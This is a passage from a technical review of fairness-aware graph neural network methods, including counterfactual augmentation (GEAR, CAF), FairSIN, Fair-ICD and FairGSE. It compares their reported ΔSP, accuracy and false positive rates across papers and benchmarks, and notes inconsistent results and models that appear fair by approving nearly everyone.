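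With contrastive learning, the loss of accuracy was larger. On NBA, ΔSP fell from 9.6 points on the original graph to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 70.8% to 59.4%. On Pokec-z, ΔSP fell from 2.4 to 1.2 and accuracy from 62.0% to 59.2%. On German Credit, ΔSP fell from 18.8 to 0.1 and accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.3%. FairGen, another graph generator, had almost the same accuracy there, 74.0%, with a ΔSP of 0.02. Since most clients in this dataset are good risks, both classifiers are probably giving nearly everyone the same rating, as FairVGNN appears to have done on the same data.

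## Counterfactual graphs and added links between groups

NIFTY flips s but keeps everything that s may have influenced. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a loan applicant whose race changes while income and postcode stay the same may not resemble any real person. GEAR addresses this by generating the graph that might have existed if s had been different. CAF searches the data for a real person from the other group with the same label. Fair-ICD uses a similar search to replace a node's neighbours from its own group with similar people from the other group.

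### GEAR: generating a counterfactual graph

Ma and colleagues designed both GEAR and the synthetic test in which NIFTY made a GCN more sensitive to changes in s. For each node, GEAR first extracts a subgraph containing the node itself and the 19 nodes most closely connected to it. An encoder turns each node in the subgraph into an embedding, and a decoder rebuilds the features and links from the embeddings and the nodes' values of s. A discriminator is trained to predict the subgraph's average s from the embeddings, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. If this works, the decoder can learn the influence of s only from the values of s themselves.

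GEAR then changes s and runs the decoder again to generate new features and links, once after changing the central node's own s and twice after giving the other nodes random values of s. As in NIFTY, the GNN learns to give the central node the same representation in every version. GEAR assumes that nothing else in the data influences s, so it treats every correlation with s as an effect of s.

Ma and colleagues measured the percentage of predictions that change when the sensitive attribute s changes and the features and links change with it. The table gives these percentages, including those for two reduced versions of GEAR.

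| Dataset | GraphSAGE | NIFTY with GraphSAGE | GEAR, no counterfactuals | GEAR, flips only | Full GEAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 17.2 | 14.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Recidivism | 8.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Credit Defaulter | 6.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Full GEAR has the lowest share on all three graphs, but most of the improvement over GraphSAGE occurs without any counterfactuals, so it must come from something else in the design, perhaps the small subgraphs. Flipping s without generating new features or links then brings the share to within half a point of the full method. The generated graphs, which were meant to address the objection, therefore contribute little to these results.

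To estimate how features and links depend on s in the two real graphs, Ma and colleagues shifted each person's features by the difference between the groups' means and recomputed the links from the new similarities. Other causal models gave generally consistent results. GEAR had less effect on ΔSP, which was 5.8 points on Recidivism and 10.4 on Credit Defaulter, compared with 8.6 and 10.9 for GraphSAGE. On the synthetic graph, GEAR's ΔSP was higher than GraphSAGE's (6.4 against 5.3).

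### CAF: searching for a real counterpart

*Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that a generator such as GEAR's has no real counterfactuals to learn from. Its method, CAF, instead looks for counterfactuals in the data. For a woman with a low credit score, for example, it looks for men with a similar background.

CAF splits each node's representation into a content part, which the classifier uses, and an environment part for whatever depends on s. For each node, it finds the ten nearest nodes with the same label but a different s, and trains the content parts to agree. It also finds ten nodes with the same s but a different label, and trains the environment parts to agree. CAF measures distance between representations because comparing whole subgraphs would take too long. Most nodes have no known label, so CAF first trains an ordinary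 GNN and uses its predictions as pseudo-labels.

Requiring the same label can correct the error that flipping s makes in the car insurance example. Two drivers from different groups with the same accident risk differ in their taste for red cars. A model that learns to treat them alike moves towards the fair price. But this works only if the labels are fair. Suppose the labels record a bank's past decisions, and the bank rejected a woman it would have accepted if she had been a man. CAF then pairs her with men the bank also rejected, who are probably worse risks, and learns to treat her like them.

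In the original experiments, CAF with GraphSAGE reduced ΔSP from 23.79 to 6.60 points on German Credit, from 8.60 to 2.29 on Recidivism and from 10.90 to 8.63 on Credit Defaulter. AUROC fell by two to three points on the two credit graphs and rose by one on Recidivism. However, the GraphSAGE scores match those in earlier papers by Agarwal and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, so they probably come from a different training set-up than CAF's. CAF's F1 on German Credit, 82.16, is also close to the 82.35 of a model that rates everyone a good risk. *FairGSE* (2025) describes this as a general problem, because fair GNNs tend to narrow the gap between groups by producing many more false positives.

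CAF's improvements were much smaller in a later test. In *Homophily-aware Supervised Contrastive Counterfactual Augmented Fair Graph Neural Network*, Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and colleagues (2026) ran CAF and plain GraphSAGE on the same splits of five datasets. CAF's ΔSP was 2.6 points lower than GraphSAGE's on German Credit, 1.4 points lower on Credit Defaulter, and within a point of it on Recidivism, NBA and Pokec-n. All these differences are smaller than the variation between splits.

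Guo and colleagues could check how good the matches were only on synthetic data, where they knew the true counterfactuals. CAF's matches were closer to the true counterfactuals than NIFTY's or GEAR's, but the data came from the same causal model that CAF assumes. In that model, s and the label are independent, so each label is equally common in both groups.

CAF requires the value of s for every node. Wang, Gu and colleagues adapted the search for cases where s is unavailable. Their method, Fairwos, learns a few combined features from the graph and uses each as a stand-in for s.

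### The argument for adding information

*FairSIN* and the Fair-ICD paper, *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, make the same argument against deleting edges and masking features. The same edge or feature can carry information about both the group and the label, so removing it lowers accuracy. Adding information from the other group can offset the bias without removing information about the label.

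The factor (1 − 2q)√d from the earlier single-feature calculation can quantify this. Suppose a Pokec-n user has 16 neighbours, one from the other region, and neighbours share the user's label at the 59% rate found in Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' sample. Deleting 14 neighbours from the user's own region or adding 14 from the other would balance the regions.

| Treatment | Neighbours | Factor for region | Factor for label |
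| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 | 3.5 | 0.72 |
| Delete 14 from the same region | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Add 14 from the other region, 59% with the same label | 30 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Add 14 from the other region, 50% with the same label | 30 | 0 | 0.53 |

In both cases, adding links keeps more of the label signal than deleting them. But adding links improves on the original graph only if the new neighbours tend to share the user's label. Random links between groups, such as FairAug's, don't necessarily connect users with the same label.

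### FairSIN: adding the other group's features

FairSIN adds features instead of links. Before aggregation, it changes each node's features x to

x + κ · m(x),

where m(x) is an estimate of the average features of the node's neighbours from the other group, and κ sets the strength (the paper writes δ). Suppose women have loans of 3 thousand euros on average and men 6 thousand, and that neighbours are typical of their group. With κ = 1, the average becomes 3 + 6 = 9 for women and 6 + 3 = 9 for men, so the gap disappears. With κ = 0.5, half of it remains. With κ = 2, the averages are 15 and 12, which is the original gap in reverse.

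FairSIN estimates these features because many nodes, including 46,134 of the 66,569 users in Pokec-n, have no neighbours from the other group. It trains an MLP on the nodes that do have such neighbours to predict those neighbours' average features from the node's own features, then uses the MLP to fill in the values for the remaining nodes.

The correction depends on how well a node's features reveal its group. If the MLP can't tell men from women, it predicts about the same values for both, and adding those values doesn't reduce the gap between the groups. This might explain why fairness on the Pokec graphs kept improving as κ rose to 10, although the simple formula predicts a large reversed gap. If the features reveal region only weakly, closing the gap takes a much larger κ. Accuracy fell at high values of κ, and the best compromise was κ = 1.

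According to a theorem in the paper, aggregation makes s easier to predict. The aggregation in the theorem adds the neighbours' average to the node's own value, which multiplies the gap g by 2 − 2q. Averaging the two instead would shrink the gap to (1 − q)g, so the theorem depends on the scale of the numbers. It also ignores their scatter. The experiments give better evidence. A trained predictor identified s more easily after a round of aggregation, and less easily when FairSIN had changed the features first.

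The paper tests three versions. FairSIN-F changes only the input features. FairSIN-G changes only the edges, by raising the weight of existing between-group edges from 1 to 1 + κ. The full method adds estimated features in every layer and also trains the GNN against a discriminator that guesses s. These are the results with GCN:

| Version | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n ΔSP | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔSP |
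| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GCN | 68.55 | 3.75 | 66.78 | 3.95 |
| FairSIN-G | 68.22 | 2.56 | 65.73 | 3.53 |
| FairSIN-F | 67.96 | 1.16 | 66.38 | 2.53 |
| Full, without added features | 68.35 | 2.51 | 65.87 | 1.98 |
| Full, without discriminator | 68.74 | 2.22 | 66.42 | 2.73 |
| Full FairSIN | 69.34 | 0.57 | 67.76 | 1.49 |

FairSIN-G can't help users who have no between-group edges, which may be why it had the smallest effect. (*FnRGNN* (2025), a method for predicting numbers instead of classes, lowers the weight of between-group edges to reduce bias. By the formula, this should make the groups easier to tell apart.)

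Across three backbones on the two Pokec graphs and Recidivism, full FairSIN lowered ΔSP and raised accuracy in all nine cases, though most of the accuracy gains were about one point or less. The paper calls the added features the most important part of the design. On their own, they gave a lower ΔSP than the discriminator alone in six of the nine cases and higher accuracy in eight. These results support the claim that adding features preserves accuracy, but the discriminator also matters for fairness.

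### Fair-ICD: replacing neighbours

Wo, Liu and colleagues designed Fair-ICD to create more mixed neighbourhoods. It keeps every between-group edge. For an edge between nodes i and j in the same group, it looks for a node k from the other group with features close to j's, and replaces i–j with i–k. It searches only the 3 to 25 nodes most similar to j, depending on the setting, so it finds no replacement for some edges.

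Suppose a woman in the bank data has four neighbours, and loan size is the only feature:

| Neighbour | Loan (thousand euros) | Closest man | New neighbour's loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 2 | Loan of 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Woman | 3 | Loan of 3 | 3 |
| Woman | 4 | None close enough | 4 (unchanged) |
| Man | 5 | Not needed | 5 (unchanged) |

The share of men among her neighbours rises from one quarter to three quarters, but the average loan rises only from 3.5 to 3.6 thousand because the method chose men with similar loans. Two random men with the male average of 6 thousand would have raised it to 5.25 thousand. The formula (1 − 2q)g assumes that neighbours are typical of their group, which close matches are not. Loan size is a proxy for gender here, and closer matches preserve more of its information about gender.

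Because of this weakness, the original objection also applies to nearest-neighbour matching. A perfect match is a real person with their own neighbours, but like NIFTY's flipped copy, it has the same features and a different s. Leaving proxies out of the comparison would avoid this, but someone then has to decide which features to compare. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, matches applicants on financial features that should legitimately determine creditworthiness, and does not claim that the matches are valid causal counterfactuals. Income could be both a legitimate feature and a proxy for s.

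On Pokec-n, Fair-ICD raised the average number of between-group neighbours from 0.73 to 8.13. The total stayed at 16.53, so each added link replaced one within a group. The between-group share rose from 4% to 49%, and it stopped near half only because the search found no match for about half of the within-group edges. If the search had matched every edge, all neighbours would have come from the other group. *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* (2025) illustrates the danger of too many between-group edges with small synthetic graphs, which were fair when half of the edges ran between groups but biased again when 80% did.

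Fair-ICD appears to use the new graph only to train an MLP, which predicts the average features of a node's new neighbours. Like FairSIN, it adds this estimate to the node's own features and then trains a GNN against a discriminator. But FairSIN estimates the average for the other group alone, which offsets the node's own group. In an evenly mixed neighbourhood of typical clients, the average loan is 4.5 thousand euros for both women and men. Adding this to the client's own loan gives 7.5 for women and 10.5 for men. The original gap of 3 remains, so by this calculation Fair-ICD's added features don't offset the bias.

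### Fair-ICD's results and comparison

With GCN on Pokec-n, accuracy rose from 68.55% to 69.06% and ΔSP fell from 3.75 to 0.67 points. The accuracy gain is within the variation between runs, but the fall in ΔSP is well outside it. With GIN and GraphSAGE, ΔSP fell to 1.36 and 1.22. Wo and colleagues tested no other dataset and did not test the new neighbours and the discriminator separately. In FairSIN's tests on the same data, a discriminator without added features lowered ΔSP to 2.51.

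To support the argument for adding information, they compare their approach with "edge-dropping" and "feature-masking":

| Strategy | Accuracy | ΔSP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GCN | 68.55 | 3.75 |
| Edge-dropping | 67.24 | 1.22 |
| Feature-masking | 66.10 | 1.69 |
| Fair-ICD | 69.06 | 0.67 |

The edge-dropping row is identical to NIFTY's row in the paper's main table, including the standard deviations, and the feature-masking row is identical to FairVGNN's. NIFTY also flips s, adds noise and normalizes weights, and its original version drops only 0.1% of edges. FairVGNN also clamps weights and trains against a discriminator. The lower accuracy could come from any of these parts, so the table doesn't show how much dropping edges or masking features lowers accuracy. FairSIN's opening figure has the same problem because it uses the same two methods to represent edge dropping and feature masking.

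The text also misreports the table. It ranks the plain GCN second on parity, ahead of edge-dropping and feature-masking, when it is actually last.

The competing methods' scores on Pokec-n all match those in the earlier FairSIN paper, but Wo and colleagues neither cite FairSIN nor compare Fair-ICD with it. FairSIN's ΔSP was slightly lower than Fair-ICD's with all three backbones (0.57 against 0.67 with GCN), and their accuracies were within 0.3 points. These differences are too small to rank the two methods, but they provide no evidence that rewiring the neighbourhoods improves on FairSIN's simpler estimate.

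### An extension of CAF that deletes edges

Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues' extension of CAF only removes edges. After the first round of training, it deletes every edge that joins two nodes with the same s but different pseudo-labels. This lowers sensitive homophily and, if the pseudo-labels are right, raises label homophily. In the invented graph of ten bank clients, the rule would delete D–E and I–J if the pseudo-labels matched the true labels. Sensitive homophily would fall from 0.80 to 0.75 and label homophily would rise from 0.70 to 0.88, but client J would have no neighbours left.

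The extension also adds two loss terms, one that pulls together the content parts of nodes with the same label and one that pushes apart the environment parts of nodes from different groups. The table shows how deleting edges changed each graph and the ΔSP of both the original CAF and the extended version.

| Dataset | Sensitive homophily | Label homophily | ΔSP, original CAF | ΔSP, extended CAF |
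| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 4.46 → 6.84 | 5.35 → 2.86 |
| Recidivism | 0.53 → 0.49 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 6.39 → 5.54 | 5.13 → 5.64 |
| Credit Defaulter | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 4.95 → 3.55 | 6.91 → 2.93 |
| NBA | 0.72 → 0.59 | 0.40 → 0.48 | 8.51 → 5.24 | 5.33 → 5.16 |
| Pokec-n | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 1.64 → 1.46 | 1.52 → 1.31 |

ΔSP fell in eight of the ten comparisons, but only the extended version's drop on Credit Defaulter was clearly larger than the variation between splits. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, never fell by more than 0.8 points and usually rose slightly. This is evidence against a general rule that deleting edges reduces accuracy.

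The pseudo-labels are a weak point. On German Credit, the fall in sensitive homophily implies that the method deleted about 23% of the edges. If all the deleted edges had joined clients with different true labels, label homophily would have risen to about 0.77 instead of 0.62. Roughly half of them must therefore have joined clients with the same label, which is not much better than the 59% expected from random deletion. Errors in the pseudo-labels can also reinforce themselves. If the first model wrongly rates a woman a bad risk, the method cuts her links to women rated good risks and keeps her links to women rated bad risks.

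### Links that record no relationship

In German Credit, Credit Defaulter and Recidivism, an edge means that two people have similar data, so a new edge may break the similarity rule but doesn't misstate a relationship. In Pokec, an edge records a friendship, and Fair-ICD's altered graph replaces nearly half of the friendships with links between strangers. Friends may share a workplace or school that their profiles don't mention, and a link to a stranger with a similar profile doesn't provide that information. Wo and colleagues don't report how often the new neighbours share a user's label, which would show how much information was lost.

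If a model also uses invented links to make predictions, a person's credit rating can depend on the data of someone they have never met, which would be hard to justify to an applicant. In link prediction, an invented link also becomes a false training example unless the training targets exclude it.

FairSIN-F doesn't invent links, but for most Pokec-n users it adds the estimated features of neighbours they don't have. In *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize methods that change links or features in isolation. Their method, FairSNR, applies counterfactual changes to the representations inside the model, so it doesn't require any claim about who might have known whom.

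## Comparing the methods on the same data

Nearly every result so far comes from a paper that introduces a method and compares it with older ones. These tests favour the new method because its designers know best how to tune it. Comparing the older methods with each other avoids this problem, if someone ran them all on the same graphs.

### Four baselines on three graphs

Ling and colleagues ran GRACE, FairDrop, NIFTY and FairAug as baselines for Graphair. Nijdam and colleagues reprinted the scores in *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations*, but swapped the baselines' Pokec-z and Pokec-n columns. This table follows Ling and colleagues' order.

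| Method | NBA accuracy | NBA ΔSP | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔSP | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n ΔSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRACE | 70.14 | 7.49 ± 3.78 | 68.25 | 6.41 ± 0.71 | 67.81 | 10.77 ± 0.68 |
| FairDrop | 69.01 | 3.66 ± 2.32 | 67.78 | 5.77 ± 1.83 | 67.32 | 4.05 ± 1.05 |
| NIFTY | 69.93 | 3.31 ± 1.52 | 67.15 | 4.40 ± 0.99 | 65.52 | 6.51 ± 0.51 |
| FairAug | 66.38 | 4.99 ± 1.02 | 69.17 | 5.28 ± 0.49 | 68.61 | 5.10 ± 0.69 |

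All three fairness methods have a lower ΔSP than GRACE, by 4 to 7 points on Pokec-n but only 0.6 to 2 points on Pokec-z. NIFTY has the lowest ΔSP on NBA and Pokec-z, and FairDrop has the lowest on Pokec-n. FairAug is the most accurate on both Pokec graphs but the least accurate on NBA.

The NBA scores need particular caution because the graph is small. If a quarter of the 403 players form the test set, about 74 of them come from the larger group and 27 from the smaller. A model that ignored group membership and predicted a high salary for half of all players would still have a ΔSP of about 9 points on average, because of chance differences between the two groups of test players. The standard deviation between runs doesn't measure this chance variation if every run uses the same test players.

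### The same method in different papers

The swapped columns can mislead anyone who compares papers. In the reprint, GRACE has a ΔSP of 10.77 on Pokec-z, while Kose and Shen report 6.20. The original figure is 6.41, so the two papers agree. For NIFTY on Pokec-n, correcting the reprint's 4.40 to the original 6.51 widens the gap with the other results. Kose and Shen report 5.18, and *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, the Fair-ICD paper, reports 1.22.

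The next table adds results from three sources for Pokec-n. The starting point is the ΔSP of GRACE in the first two rows and of a plain GCN in the others.

| Source | Data | Starting point | NIFTY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ling and colleagues | 66,569 users, 59 features | 10.77 | 6.51 |
| Kose and Shen | 6,185 users | 8.85 | 5.18 |
| Dong and colleagues (benchmark) | 66,569 users, 265 features | 14.7 | 2.42 |
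| Qian and colleagues | 66,569 users, 69 features | 7.84 | 5.66 |
| Wo and colleagues | 66,569 users, 266 features | 3.75 | 1.22 |
| Lu and colleagues | different label | 1.56 | 2.34 |

The plain GCN's gap varies even more across papers than NIFTY's, from 1.56 to 14.7 points. NIFTY therefore removes five sixths of the gap in one paper, removes just over a quarter in another, and widens it in a third.

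One cause is that the name Pokec-n covers several datasets. Kose and Shen used less than a tenth of the users, and the number of features ranges from 59 to 266 across papers. Lu and colleagues grouped the fields of work into two classes differently from the other papers. Most methods then reached 81 to 91% accuracy, compared with 64 to 71% elsewhere, so they were in effect solving a different task. The papers also give different edge counts, but at least some of these differences come only from how edges are counted. Qian and colleagues list 517,047 edges. Counting each in both directions and adding an edge from every user to themselves gives 1,100,663, the figure in *FairGSE*.

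The studies also differ in how NIFTY was trained. Kose and Shen trained it without labels and then fitted a classifier to 90% of the users, whereas Wo and colleagues used labels throughout. None of these papers reports training NIFTY both ways on the same data, so how much this difference affects the results is unknown.

The effect of the backbone is easier to measure. In Wo and colleagues' tests, NIFTY cut ΔSP by about two thirds with GCN, from 3.75 to 1.22, but did not reduce it with GIN, where ΔSP went from 3.71 to 3.84.

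Tuning can also make a method look better than it is. Nijdam and colleagues tried three values for each of three settings, 27 combinations in all, and reported the best result. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best would still score about two points above the average.

Finally, scores depend on the rule for choosing which stage of training to report, and the effect of a rule is unpredictable. In Qian and colleagues' test of NIFTY on German Credit, choosing the stage with the lowest validation loss gave a ΔSP of 8.16 points, the highest of the three rules. In a second comparison in their appendix, the same rule on the same dataset gave the lowest ΔSP, 1.09. For FairGNN on NBA, the lowest-loss rule gave a ΔSP of 6.98, while FairGNN's own rule gave 1.78.

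These differences are as large as the gains papers claim for new methods. Graphair's lead over the best of the four baselines was about two points on each Pokec graph, and Fair-ICD's lead over NIFTY on Pokec-n was half a point with GCN. NIFTY's ΔSP on Pokec-n varies by more than five points between papers. The order of two methods can also change between papers. On Pokec-z, FairAug's ΔSP was 2.6 points lower than NIFTY's in Kose and Shen's tests but 0.9 points higher in Ling and colleagues' tests.

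### Approving everyone

A low ΔSP can also mean that a model approves nearly everyone, as FairVGNN seems to have done on German Credit. In the invented bank example, a model that approved all ten clients would approve 100% of each group, both among all clients and among the good risks, so both gaps would be zero.

| Measure | Original model | Approving everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ΔSP | 40 | 0 |
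| ΔEO | 25 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| F1 | 71% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 100% |

The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that a model labels positive, which here is the share of bad risks who get approval. It is the only measure in the table that gets worse. Equalized odds wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both groups' false positive rates would be 100%.

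*FairGSE* documents this behaviour in real tests. These are its results for Credit Defaulter, with GCN as the backbone:

| Method | False positive rate | ΔSP | ΔEO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GCN | 45.96 | 14.63 | 12.31 |
| EDITS | 42.73 | 11.54 | 9.66 |
| FairVGNN | 90.70 | 3.06 | 1.43 |
| FairSIN | 99.76 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| FairGSE | 41.45 | 5.09 | 3.37 |

FairSIN's accuracy of 77.88% and F1 of 87.56% are exactly those of a model that predicts no default for anyone. Both are higher than the plain GCN's (75.71% and 83.97%), so someone who looked only at accuracy, F1 and the two gaps would conclude that FairSIN was better in every way. Its AUROC of 71.99 shows that it could still rank users by risk. A different cut-off might make its predictions useful, but would require measuring the gaps again.

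FairSIN classifies nearly all customers as non-defaulters, although *FairGSE* describes it as classifying them as defaulters. The positive label covers 78% of users, so it must mean that a user did not default. A bank relying on FairSIN would lend to almost everyone, including nearly all of those who would default.

The problem is less common when the two labels are about equally frequent, because giving everyone the same label then greatly reduces accuracy. On Pokec-n, FairSIN's false positive rate was 23.9%, slightly below the plain GCN's 27.1%, and FairVGNN's was 30.4%. On Pokec-z, FairVGNN's rate averaged 59.0% with a standard deviation of 26.8 points, so it probably gave most users the positive label in only some runs.

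FairGSE, developed by Ye, Lu and colleagues, is meant to avoid this by learning a weight for each existing edge. It maximizes structural entropy, which rises when the edge weight is spread more evenly over the nodes and when more of it runs between groups. On Credit Defaulter, it lowered ΔSP by 9.5 points without raising the false positive rate. When the developers replaced the learned weights with random alterations, the gaps stayed small but the false positive rate rose sharply.

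Their theorem about false positives can't hold as stated. It limits any trained classifier's false positive rate to r/(1 + r), where r is the share of negative nodes, plus a term that is zero when the entropy is at its maximum. At maximum entropy, the limit is therefore at most one half, but a classifier that labels every node positive has a false positive rate of 100% on any graph.

A model can also close both gaps by giving everyone the negative label. When Qian and colleagues chose the FairGNN model with the highest validation AUROC on NBA, both gaps were zero, but so was F1, because the model gave no player the positive label. Their own selection rule would reject such a model. It takes the stage of training with the lowest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO, among those where validation accuracy, AUROC and F1 are all at least 90% of their best values. However, on Credit Defaulter this rule can favour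 a model that gives everyone the positive label, because such a model has high accuracy and F1 there and may also have a high AUROC.

### Do the edges carry useful information?

Qian and colleagues also asked whether the standard graphs are suitable for testing these methods. If an MLP, which ignores the edges, predicts as well as a GCN, there is little reason to use a graph. They trained an MLP, a GCN and NIFTY under their selection rule.

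| Dataset | MLP AUROC | GCN AUROC | NIFTY AUROC | MLP ΔSP | GCN ΔSP | NIFTY ΔSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 72.45 | 73.79 | 69.30 | 7.25 | 36.67 | 4.79 |
| Recidivism | 90.69 | 88.76 | 81.27 | 0.76 | 7.43 | 5.04 |
| Credit Defaulter | 71.36 | 67.61 | 68.93 | 2.26 | 11.47 | 8.56 |
| Pokec-z | 70.84 | 74.86 | 70.45 | 2.76 | 4.76 | 3.51 |
| Pokec-n | 72.10 | 74.89 | 68.75 | 6.57 | 7.84 | 5.66 |
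| NBA | 72.48 | 76.95 | 69.27 | 4.00 | 2.03 | 6.21 |

On the first three graphs, whose edges link similar records, the GCN gained at most 1.3 points of AUROC over the MLP and had a much higher ΔSP. The counts of edges by group and label help explain why. In German Credit, 59% of edges join clients with the same label, but 58% would do so by chance because 70% of clients are good risks. The edges therefore carry almost no direct information about who is a good risk. In Recidivism, the edges carry some information about the label, since 78% join people with the same label, against 53% by chance. But those edges come from features that the MLP already has, and the MLP reaches an AUROC of 90.7 without the edges.

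The MLP's low ΔSP on Credit Defaulter is misleading, though. It averaged 2.26 points over five runs with a standard deviation of 4.51, which four runs with a gap of zero and one with a gap of 11.3 would produce. The reported means and standard deviations for accuracy, F1 and ΔEO also match four runs that predicted no default for anyone and one ordinary run. This is very probably another case of a model looking fair because it approved everyone, here in four of the five runs. The MLP's higher AUROC is unaffected.

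Real social links help on Pokec-z, Pokec-n and NBA, where the GCN's AUROC was 2.8 to 4.5 points higher than the MLP's. Qian and colleagues' conclusion that a lack of useful information in the edges is the main problem with all six datasets is therefore too broad. But NIFTY's AUROC was below the MLP's on all six graphs, so the MLP ranked people better even though it ignores the graph. NIFTY's ΔSP was lower than the MLP's only on German Credit and Pokec-n.

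### The replacement datasets

Qian and colleagues built seven new datasets in which the edges should help prediction but also increase bias. Two, Syn-1 and Syn-2, are synthetic graphs of 5,000 nodes, where the chance of a link between two nodes depends on their groups and labels. Three are edited versions of the similarity graphs. The last two, Sport and Occupation, come from Twitter. Sport links 3,508 basketball and baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute and the sport as the label. Occupation links 6,951 people in psychology or computer science, with gender as the sensitive attribute and the field as the label. Each cell gives AUROC, then ΔSP.

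| Dataset | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syn-1 | 87.25 / 1.76 | 94.63 / 10.97 | 93.07 / 1.77 | 88.52 / 15.77 |
| Syn-2 | 78.51 / 10.52 | 86.69 / 22.04 | 82.82 / 1.17 | 80.10 / 31.87 |
| New German Credit | 72.45 / 7.25 | 87.19 / 24.52 | 83.81 / 18.85 | 80.13 / 4.33 |
| New Recidivism | 90.69 / 0.76 | 96.37 / 9.99 | 95.78 / 9.25 | 87.02 / 5.40 |
| New Credit Defaulter | 71.36 / 2.26 | 91.52 / 16.86 | 84.27 / 6.76 | 76.41 / 6.85 |
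| Sport | 73.46 / 30.44 | 98.67 / 81.13 | 98.71 / 78.49 | 96.84 / 70.21 |
| Occupation | 85.18 / 21.43 | 87.89 / 25.24 | 86.47 / 22.75 | 83.27 / 20.89 |

The GCN had a higher AUROC and a higher ΔSP than the MLP on all seven datasets, as Qian and colleagues intended. NIFTY, the only augmentation method they tested, lowered the GCN's ΔSP on five datasets but raised it by 5 to 10 points on the synthetic graphs. Half of the features in those graphs depend on the group, and NIFTY leaves them unchanged when it flips a node's group, which may be why it did not lower ΔSP there.

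The edited graphs are also flawed because their edges were chosen using node labels. To make New German Credit, Qian and colleagues deleted 4,000 edges between good and bad credit risks of the same gender and added 2,500 between clients with the same gender and label. They don't mention excluding test clients, so the new edges probably reveal some test labels. For Credit Defaulter, they report deleting 30,000 edges between users of the same age group with different labels, but their edge totals show it was 300,000, nearly nine tenths of all such edges. This raised the GCN's AUROC from 67.61 to 91.52. A bank can't choose edges this way for new customers because it doesn't know their outcomes yet.

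On Sport, ΔSP is a poor goal. About 92% of the white players play baseball, compared with 7% of the Black players, so a perfect predictor would have a ΔSP of 86 points. A classifier with a ΔSP of zero could classify at most 57% of players correctly. The GCN's ΔSP of 81 points is therefore not a sign of unfairness, and its ΔEO of 3.5 points describes its errors better. Occupation has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the true labels differ by about 34 points between men and women.

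### Rankings in benchmarks

Dong and colleagues' benchmark covers ten methods, including four that change features or edges: NIFTY, EDITS, FairVGNN and FairEdit (which modifies edges). It does not include FairDrop, FairAug or Graphair. The benchmark uses GCN as the default backbone, runs each method three times, and uses the settings with the lowest validation loss. The cells again give AUROC, then ΔSP.

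| Method | German Credit | Credit Defaulter | Recidivism | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 67.36 / 32.4 | 62.62 / 20.6 | 84.60 / 8.54 | 64.16 / 10.4 | 67.05 / 14.7 |
| NIFTY | 62.94 / 0.26 | 61.85 / 12.5 | 85.58 / 7.88 | 62.58 / 2.48 | 66.78 / 2.42 |
| EDITS | 60.02 / 0.18 | 61.14 / 10.7 | 92.34 / 7.36 | out of memory | out of memory |
| FairEdit | 56.30 / 3.15 | 62.50 / 1.95 | 81.97 / 7.39 | out of memory | out of memory |
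| FairVGNN | 65.48 / 3.13 | 68.81 / 9.93 | 84.74 / 6.54 | 71.19 / 6.33 | 70.14 / 5.31 |
| FairWalk | 54.05 / 3.36 | 55.51 / 6.20 | 72.09 / 4.67 | 64.92 / 0.60 | 61.52 / 0.29 |

All four augmentation methods lowered ΔSP on every graph they could process, but their ranking changed from graph to graph. EDITS had the lowest ΔSP of the four on German Credit, FairEdit on Credit Defaulter, FairVGNN on Recidivism and NIFTY on both Pokec graphs. FairVGNN had the highest AUROC on these five graphs except on Recidivism. Only NIFTY also ran on the benchmark's other two graphs, which are co-authorship networks. The paper's average rankings leave out cases where a method ran out of memory, so they cover only three of the seven datasets for EDITS and FairEdit.

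Dong and colleagues recommend the four augmentation methods to users who want to balance prediction and fairness. For the smallest gaps, they recommend FairWalk and CrossWalk, which learn from random walks and ignore the features. That advice suits some graphs better than others. On German Credit, CrossWalk had a ΔSP of 0.35 but an AUROC of 51.4, so it ranked clients barely better than chance.

The plain GCN may also have been poorly trained. Its AUROC on German Credit was 67.36, compared with 73.79 in Qian and colleagues' tests. The benchmark also has no MLP to show how well the features alone predict the labels. The very low ΔSP of NIFTY and EDITS on German Credit could also come from approving nearly everyone, which AUROC would not reveal.

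More recent work has widened the range of data and methods. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) turns to knowledge graphs, which record facts as links between entities such as people and places. In 2026, Lu and colleagues compared their subgraph filtering with ten other models on five datasets. For the plain GCN and three of the methods covered here, ΔSP was:

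| Method | NBA | German Credit | Credit Defaulter | Income | Pokec-n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 9.50 | 6.45 | 3.45 | 14.68 | 1.56 |
| NIFTY | 11.02 | 4.95 | 0.69 | 4.24 | 2.34 |
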